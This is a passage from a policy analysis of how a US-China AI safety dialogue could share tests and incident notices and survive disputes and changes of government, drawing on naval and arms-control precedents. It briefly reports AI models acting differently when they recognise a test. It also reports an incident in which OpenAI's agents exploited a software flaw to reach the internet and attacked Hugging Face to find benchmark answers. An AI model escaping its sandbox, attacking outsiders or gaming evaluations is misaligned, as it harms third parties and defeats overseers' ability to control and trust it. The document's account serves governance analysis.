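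Each country also belongs to groups that leave the other out. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which has since started work in Shanghai. Xiao says some in Washington see it as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI. The international network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and five other members, but not China. This complicates shared testing. If Britain's institute gives CAISI a test for biological risks, CAISI shouldn't pass it on to a Chinese institute without British consent, so it could offer China only the tests it owns or has permission to share.

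Many smaller countries would be wary of rules that two powers wrote for everyone. Cai says that AI governance cannot become a closed club and must include the Global South. Other Chinese scholars are less worried. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the state, argues that only China and the United States have the capacity and resources to lead work on an effective framework. On the American side, Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment takes a similar view and wants the two countries to build the foundation for a wider conversation.

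In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons objected that they would carry most of the duties. They obtained a stronger guarantee of access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Nearly every country eventually joined, though India refused and later built a bomb.

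How much the participation of other countries matters depends on the commitment. If France and the United Arab Emirates stayed out of an incident channel, it would still carry reports of American and Chinese accidents, but not French and Emirati ones. Their absence would seriously weaken a limit on training, because a company could rent chips in the Gulf or Malaysia to avoid it, and a developer such as France's Mistral would have no duty to comply.

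Third countries can also be victims, but the illustrative clause does little for them. It would have required Washington to warn Beijing about the Medicare portal within a day of OpenAI's report, but would not have required it to warn Canberra. The clause should require the reporting government to inform the affected country before the other government, or at least at the same time. Other governments could join by adopting the same domestic rule and naming an office. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua similarly proposes extending the Lima position on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, then taking it to the UN. As a smaller step that Washington might tolerate, both offices could send yearly totals of their notices to the UN's scientific panel on AI, created in 2025.

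### Secret tests and public trust

Governments have good reason to keep test details and incident notices secret, since both can help an attacker. Many experts agree. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, warns against disclosing sensitive information that could help malicious actors.

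A researcher learns very little from reading only that "the model passed". If the model behaved well because it recognised the test, the pass is worthless, and it may take someone reading the full record to notice. Shared public evidence about past attacks is also scarce. Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) launched a network of laboratories, security firms and international organisations to address this shortage.

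Suppose CAISI and a Shanghai institute both test a new Chinese model for biological risks and announce that it is safe to release. There are at least four ways to give outsiders some reason to believe them.

**The two institutes could publish the threshold for failure but keep the test questions secret.** They could announce in advance that a model fails if it raises the share of untrained people who complete a certain laboratory task from, say, 10 to 30 per cent, and later publish the score, the margin of error and the number of participants. Outsiders could then argue that 30 per cent is too high, but they couldn't tell whether the task was too easy or whether the testers had tried hard enough to get the model to help. Publishing this much has almost no downside and should be the minimum.

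**Outside experts with security clearances could review secret records.** In 1995 JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, studied secret data on American nuclear weapons and published a short summary. They concluded that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without even very small test explosions, which helped President Bill Clinton decide to seek a complete test ban. People who couldn't see the data could still judge whether to trust the scientists. This would be harder for AI because an American clearance doesn't give access to secret records in China, and foreigners would give less weight to a Chinese reviewer employed by the state. Each country could clear its own reviewers, and experts from a third country such as Singapore could read selected records from both. The reviewers would need a written right to publish one sentence of disagreement, since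 otherwise nobody could tell whether their silence meant they agreed.

CAISI and a Chinese institute could jointly test one open model from each country, using harmless questions, and publish everything. American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's open Llama 3.1 model in 2024 and learned that small differences in method could change the scores. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Two years later their governments brought into force a testing treaty they had signed in 1974. A joint exercise shows that the testers are competent and that their methods agree, but it doesn't show what happened in a later secret test, which either side could run less carefully.

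**Delayed publication.** Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. Incident accounts could follow the same rule, with an extension only if a named official explains in writing what danger remains. Researchers could then learn why an incident happened. In the Hugging Face attack, according to OpenAI's account as summarised by The Decoder, the models used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face to look for solutions to the benchmark OpenAI was testing them on. A bare notice with dates and the victim's name would have left out that reason. A long delay would waste much of the benefit, though, because laboratories replace their leading models every few months.

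Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests an even easier start, which he calls "selective sharing". The two sides would begin by sharing limited information, including about incidents that are already public. They could discuss the Hugging Face incident now without revealing any secrets, and publish what they learned.

These methods work best together. Joint exercises and published thresholds could begin at once, because neither exposes anything dangerous. Delayed publication suits incidents, because the flaw behind a break-in is usually no longer useful to attackers once someone has fixed it. A recipe for a virus stays dangerous for decades, so biological tests need cleared reviewers instead. The clause now forbids the receiving government to publish a notice, and it would also need a small addition saying that the developer and its own government may still publish theirs.

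### A short test of acceptability

1. Could an engineer at a laboratory learn from the text what to report, to whom and by when?
2. Do the two governments publish the thresholds, the yearly number of notices and every missed deadline?
3. Has someone whom neither government employs examined the secret tests, with a right to disagree in public?
4. Does an affected third country hear no later than the other power does, and may other countries join on the same terms?
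5. Does the text leave stricter limits possible, and do the leaders avoid claiming that it has made AI safe?

The illustrative clause passes on the first question but, as drafted, fails on the next three. A few added sentences would fix it on the second and fourth. Fixing it on the third would take longer because both countries' secrecy authorities would have to approve the reviewers.

Several groups would dispute the test. Scher and colleagues could answer yes to all five questions and still call the outcome inadequate, because laboratories could keep building more powerful systems. R Street would object to the fifth question because its wording allows the drift towards limits that R Street fears. Intelligence agencies in both countries would resist the third question. On the fourth question, Beijing would probably ask for a formal UN role, while the Trump administration might object even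 to sending the UN a yearly total.

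## Keeping the dialogue alive through disputes and changes of government

If the United States and China opened an incident channel in 2027, a new American president would inherit it in January 2029. By then the two governments would probably also have quarrelled over Taiwan, chips or a spying case. A durable channel keeps working through both kinds of trouble, and outsiders can judge its durability by four things:

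1. Meetings take place on schedule, or soon afterwards.
2. Mostly the same working-level staff attend them.
3. Officials use the channel in a crisis, even one that embarrasses them.
4. It survives a change of leader in either country.

Outsiders can seldom check the second point because governments rarely publish the names of junior delegates. The third point is the most important, and easy cases can make a channel look better than it is. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2013) reports that the two militaries first used their new hotline in May 2008, to discuss American relief flights after an earthquake in Sichuan. In March 2009, when Chinese ships harassed American surveillance ships, Defense Secretary Robert Gates did not use it.

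### Two agreements on accidents at sea

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships sometimes bumped into each other, and their aircraft made threatening passes. According to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 took only two nine-day sessions to negotiate because naval staffs discussed practical matters away from political attention. The agreement forbids mock attacks and requires surveillance ships to keep a safe distance. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side reports incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and the two sides meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

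The agreement faced a serious test in 1980, a few months after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. The US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days near the USS Harlan County, which was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the head of the Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, objected that the Soviets might then claim a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The Americans went, but declined the extravagant outings that used to accompany the talks.

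The reviews also changed how crews behaved. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, the harassment stopped. The US Navy had in turn changed how its planes approached Soviet bombers. Lehman was a hawk who wanted a much larger fleet to confront the Soviet navy, so his praise is fairly credible.

The agreement remained in force after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the reviews continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In June 2016 the Americans used one to complain about close encounters, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents* (2016). But the latest review listed in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) took place in May 2021, nine months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.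 Even these reviews seem to have stopped when the risk of a clash was rising.

The United States and China signed their own Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. In Kan's words, it "only arranged meetings". It did not set rules for encounters or provide a way to communicate in a crisis. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane in April 2001, the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, could not get the Foreign Ministry or the military to answer his calls. Prueher had previously commanded American forces in the Pacific and had visited China in 1997 partly to build such contacts.

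The United States and China held no maritime meetings in 2007 and no full session in 2011. In December 2020, Chinese officials did not join a three-day video conference, The Diplomat (2020) reported. The American commander in the region called this another example of China not honouring its agreements, while China's navy blamed the Americans for trying to impose their own agenda. After a session in December 2021, the talks stopped until April 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024).

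However, the maritime talks continued after the American change of government in January 2025. Officers met in Hawaii that November for discussions that Beijing called "frank and constructive", according to Ships and Ports' *US, China Hold Maritime Security Talks in Hawaii*.

### The eight channels China closed in August 2022

On 5 August 2022, days after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled three military channels and suspended five civilian ones. CGTN (2022), a Chinese state broadcaster, published the full list.

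| Channel | When it resumed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | November 2022, after Biden and Xi met in Bali | 3 months |
| Counter-narcotics | November 2023, when Biden and Xi met near San Francisco | 15 months |
| Defence policy talks | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Maritime consultations | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Repatriation of illegal immigrants | By late June 2024, when a charter flight returned 116 people | About 23 months |
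| Talks between regional military commanders | September 2024, by video | 25 months |
| Cooperation against transnational crime | Apparently in stages from early 2024 | Unclear |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases | No clear public date | Unclear |

The military talks, which are the most useful in an emergency, all stayed closed for more than a year. Beijing also didn't answer calls from the Pentagon in August 2022, according to South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi's Taiwan trip*. The climate talks resumed first, but ended after Trump returned to office because his administration didn't want them. A channel can therefore recover quickly from a dispute and still fail after an election, while the maritime talks recovered slowly but continued after the change of government.

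In July 2024, China suspended arms-control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The two sides had held only one round, in November 2023. Biden and Xi still affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024, but their officials had no regular meeting at which to turn that statement into a procedure.

Presidents of both parties, including Trump in 2018, renewed the 1979 US-China science and technology agreement for more than four decades. By 2023 many in Congress thought it helped China acquire American technology. The Biden administration extended it twice for six months, let it lapse in August 2024, and signed a five-year renewal that December. The new version covers only basic research between government bodies and adds protections for researchers and data. It excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI, so it can't serve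 as the legal basis for the AI dialogue. But the renewal shows that governments can sometimes keep a channel open by dropping its most contested part.

### What so few cases can prove

The maritime consultations had annual meetings and still broke down, which is enough to show that regular meetings don't guarantee a channel will last. It is much harder to show that a feature caused a channel to last, because two governments that both want a channel will probably keep it open and also give it good staff and regular meetings.

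The sea agreements also addressed different problems. American and Soviet ships spied on each other, and neither navy wanted a collision. China wants American surveillance ships and planes to stay farther from its coast, so some risk of collision may suit it. Kan records the view that confrontations between the US and China come from competing interests rather than misunderstandings. If that is right, they might have continued even if the 1998 agreement had copied the 1972 one word for word.

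Runaway AI agents look more like the Soviet case in this respect, since neither government wants one loose in its hospitals. But an accident in a government's own laboratory is closer to the Chinese case, because the government may want to hide it.

By a rough count, the United States or China broke off or cut back important official contacts in 1989, 1995–96, 1999, 2001, 2008, 2010, 2022 and 2024. That is about one rupture every four or five years, so another before January 2029 would not be surprising. Five of the eight concerned Taiwan. The United States initiated some of the ruptures, including in 1989, when it suspended military contacts after the killings around Tiananmen Square.

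### Testing the usual advice

People who design such channels usually recommend basing them in permanent institutions. The maritime consultations were based in the US Pacific command and the Chinese navy. This didn't prevent their suspension in 2022, but it may have helped them restart, because the same organisations were meeting in the old format less than five months after Biden and Xi agreed to reopen military talks. The Geneva AI talks had no permanent institutional base. Asia Society notes that one of the American delegation's two leaders held a special State Department post that did not outlast the change of administration.

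Technical working groups helped the American and Soviet navies because an admiral could go home and change a flying procedure. They did less in the US-China maritime consultations, because experts can't do much about a problem that one delegation considers political. In 2008 the Chinese side wanted to add policy differences to the agenda, and in 2010 it blamed any risk of an accident on American operations.

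A fixed calendar seems to help when missing a meeting has consequences. The 1972 agreement was binding and specified annual reviews, so Cifrino could argue that postponing one would put the whole agreement at risk. A missed maritime meeting led to little more than an angry statement from an American admiral. How an agreement expires also matters. The 1972 agreement renews automatically every three years unless one side gives notice, whereas the science agreement had to be signed again, which gave its opponents a deadline to organise around.

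The evidence on small early results is mixed. Within a year of signing, the United States and the Soviet Union had extended their agreement so that it also protected merchant ships from mock attacks. The United States and China took eight years to hold their first joint exercise under the maritime agreement, a search-and-rescue drill in 2006. This contrast supports seeking small results early, but in 2022 China suspended cooperation on climate and drugs, which Washington valued highly. A result that only one side wants gives the other side something to withhold, so early results should benefit both. An exchange of incident notices would do that as long as both sides had something to report.

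The naval cases offer little evidence about protecting shared information, because two crews that nearly collide already know most of the facts. The science agreement is better evidence, since worries about technology theft almost ended it. Publicity can also do damage. In June 2021 a British destroyer with journalists on board passed close to Crimea, and Russian warships and fighters confronted it. Anthony and colleagues point out that Britain and Russia could have discussed the incident confidentially under an existing agreement, but only if the journalists had kept quiet. A leaked notice about a Chinese AI agent would put similar pressure on both governments to argue in public.

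Separating a channel from trade disputes has worked at least once. In 1980 the naval review went ahead even though President Jimmy Carter had embargoed grain sales to the Soviet Union. Such a separation would not have helped in 2022 or 2024, when the dispute was about Taiwan. No chip dispute caused any of the eight ruptures, but the broad American controls on advanced chips began only in October 2022, so that record is short.

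### Track 2 as a memory

A new American president replaces about 4,000 political appointees, many of whom take what they know to think tanks, universities and companies. Track 2 talks, which involve only private experts, can keep those people in contact with China. Participants from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University discussed AI and nuclear command under both Trump and Biden, years before the Lima statement. Their influence on the statement is hard to establish, but the officials who negotiated it could draw on people who had already worked through the wording.

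Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* argues that unofficial talks can handle most of the work on specific problems, such as how each army would carry out a rule on autonomous weapons. Such talks are already plentiful, and Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. The bigger problem may be that officials don't use them. Asia Society says American officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community by mid-2026.

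Track 2 also has drawbacks. Retired American and Chinese generals began the Sanya Initiative, a series of unofficial meetings, in 2008. Two years later they had to postpone one because Beijing had suspended official military contacts over arms sales to Taiwan, so the unofficial channel was unavailable when it might have been most useful. Participants can end up lobbying for one of the governments. Kan also reports that the Chinese participants asked the Americans to help with Beijing's objections to US laws, and that the leader of the American group later published an article criticising the Taiwan Relations Act.

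These experts are therefore better at preserving knowledge than at negotiating. They can't guarantee that officials will answer a call from the other side, but they can remember why the two sides rejected a definition in 2027, which would save a new official from proposing it again in 2029.

### A channel that grew out of trade talks

The present AI dialogue has hardly any record on the four tests. It has held one or two sessions, depending on how they are counted. It has no publicly named technical leads, so outsiders cannot track whether the same people stay involved, and it has not been through any known crisis.

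The dialogue's link to trade helps for now because Bessent and He Lifeng already meet often. But if the trade talks collapsed, the AI talks would lose both the officials who lead them and their meeting schedule. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, less than four weeks after Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami. They will probably extend it, as they did in September. But as long as the dialogue depends on repeated extensions, a dispute over soybeans could still delay it by months.

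The leaders' rapport also supports the dialogue. Trump said in Shenzhen that as long as he and Xi are in charge, "we are never going to have a problem", according to The Straits Times. Ambassador Prueher's unanswered calls in 2001 are a warning about relying on such ties, though a president has more influence than an ambassador. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told the newspaper that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents no longer have to intervene in every dispute.

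The first major personnel change may come in Beijing. The Communist Party holds its next congress in autumn 2027, when He Lifeng will be 72 and may well retire. New government appointments would follow in March 2028, ten months before the American inauguration. Xi will probably stay, which would give China more continuity at the top, but Bessent's successor could still have a Chinese counterpart who had never attended an AI session.

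### Chip controls in or out

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Xi then welcomed Trump warmly, and the Chinese readout covered AI safety without mentioning chips. This suggests that the leaders can keep AI safety separate from chip controls, but the evidence is modest because Xi was hosting a large regional summit and had his own reasons for wanting it to go well.

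The main argument for keeping export controls out of the AI talks is that Washington changes its chip rules often, so a dialogue that stopped each time would barely function. The two countries already discuss these controls in economic channels, and Kimmel thinks those discussions should stay there. Mixing the subjects would also invite Chinese officials to offer safety measures in exchange for chips. Sheehan thinks the Americans should walk away if that trade is all the Chinese want.

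China resisted this separation in 2024. According to Project Syndicate, many Chinese experts considered the American approach disingenuous, or a gambit to keep China in second place. They thought the dangers of AI were abstract or distant, whereas the controls were already harming Chinese companies. The attacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026 have made the dangers less abstract, but the rest of the objection still has force because the controls stay in place while the two sides talk about safety. Leaving the controls off the agenda therefore suits Washington better than Beijing.

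AI safety and export controls also overlap in substance. In June 2026 the US government used export-control law to restrict access to Anthropic's models on safety grounds. Any limit on training would restrict what developers may do with chips, and inspectors would probably have to count the chips. A Chinese negotiator could fairly say that nobody can discuss such a limit without discussing who is allowed to have the chips.

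How far to separate AI safety talks from export controls should therefore depend on the commitment. Warning that an AI agent has entered a hospital network and exchanging basic testing methods don't depend on who may buy Nvidia's products, so talks on those subjects can leave chips out. Any serious talks on limiting AI development would have to include chips, which is one more reason to keep such limits out of the channel for emergency warnings. In the meantime, the two governments could discuss export controls in the trade consultations shortly before each AI meeting. A Chinese delegate could then tell Beijing that somebody had raised the subject, and the technical group could spend its time on AI agents.

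### What to put in place before January 2029

The two governments could do several things together:

- They could sign a text by the end of 2027 that renews itself every three years unless one side gives six months' notice. A new president would then have to decide to leave, instead of merely letting the agreement expire.
- Before the American election of 7 November 2028, they could fix the date of a technical meeting for spring 2029. The new administration could still cancel it, but it would start with an appointment rather than an empty calendar.
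- The two incident offices could exchange a test message every working day. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline did this every hour, so a fault or a refusal would show quickly.
- The text could say that disputes over Taiwan, tariffs or chips do not suspend incident notices. Beijing might break this promise in a serious crisis. It would at least have to break a specific promise, which it didn't have to do with most of the channels it closed in 2022.

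In Washington, career officials should run the incident office and the technical groups, because they normally stay when the president changes. They should also keep a handover file with the agreed definitions, the unresolved disputes and the names of people who answer messages. The file could be ready for both candidates' transition teams by autumn 2028. Congress could give the office its own budget line, so that a new Treasury secretary with no interest in AI couldn't let it lapse.

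Beijing's deadline is earlier. It could now appoint He Lifeng a deputy who is likely to stay after the 2027 congress, and later have the new leadership reconfirm the office's permission to send notices. Each government could also give one research institute a copy of the agreed definitions and the minutes that aren't secret. If the official dialogue stopped for two years, as the military ones did, the people who restarted it could consult these documents.

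### Early signs that a channel is failing

A single missed meeting doesn't prove that either side has abandoned the dialogue. The American and Russian navies held no review in 2020 because of the pandemic, but they met the following May. It is more worrying if one side postpones a meeting and won't propose another date, or agrees to a date and doesn't attend.

Changes in the agenda can be an earlier sign of trouble. If delegates to a technical group start asking to discuss Taiwan or sanctions, as Chinese officers asked to discuss policy differences in 2008, the experts may soon have nothing they are allowed to settle. A sudden drop in the delegates' rank can also be a sign of trouble, or it can mean that the work has become routine. Checking whether the junior delegates can still get answers from their governments helps distinguish the two.

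Public statements can also suggest that the channel is at risk. One government might stop mentioning it in its readouts, or an official might start describing it as a favour that depends on the other side's good behaviour. After that, the government could easily suspend the channel as part of its next set of countermeasures.

Slower replies to the daily test messages would probably be the first warning. If the Chinese office usually replies in ten minutes but starts taking ten hours after the United States sells arms to Taiwan, somebody has probably told the staff to ask permission before replying. The American side should raise the delay at once, before it needs an answer about a real incident.
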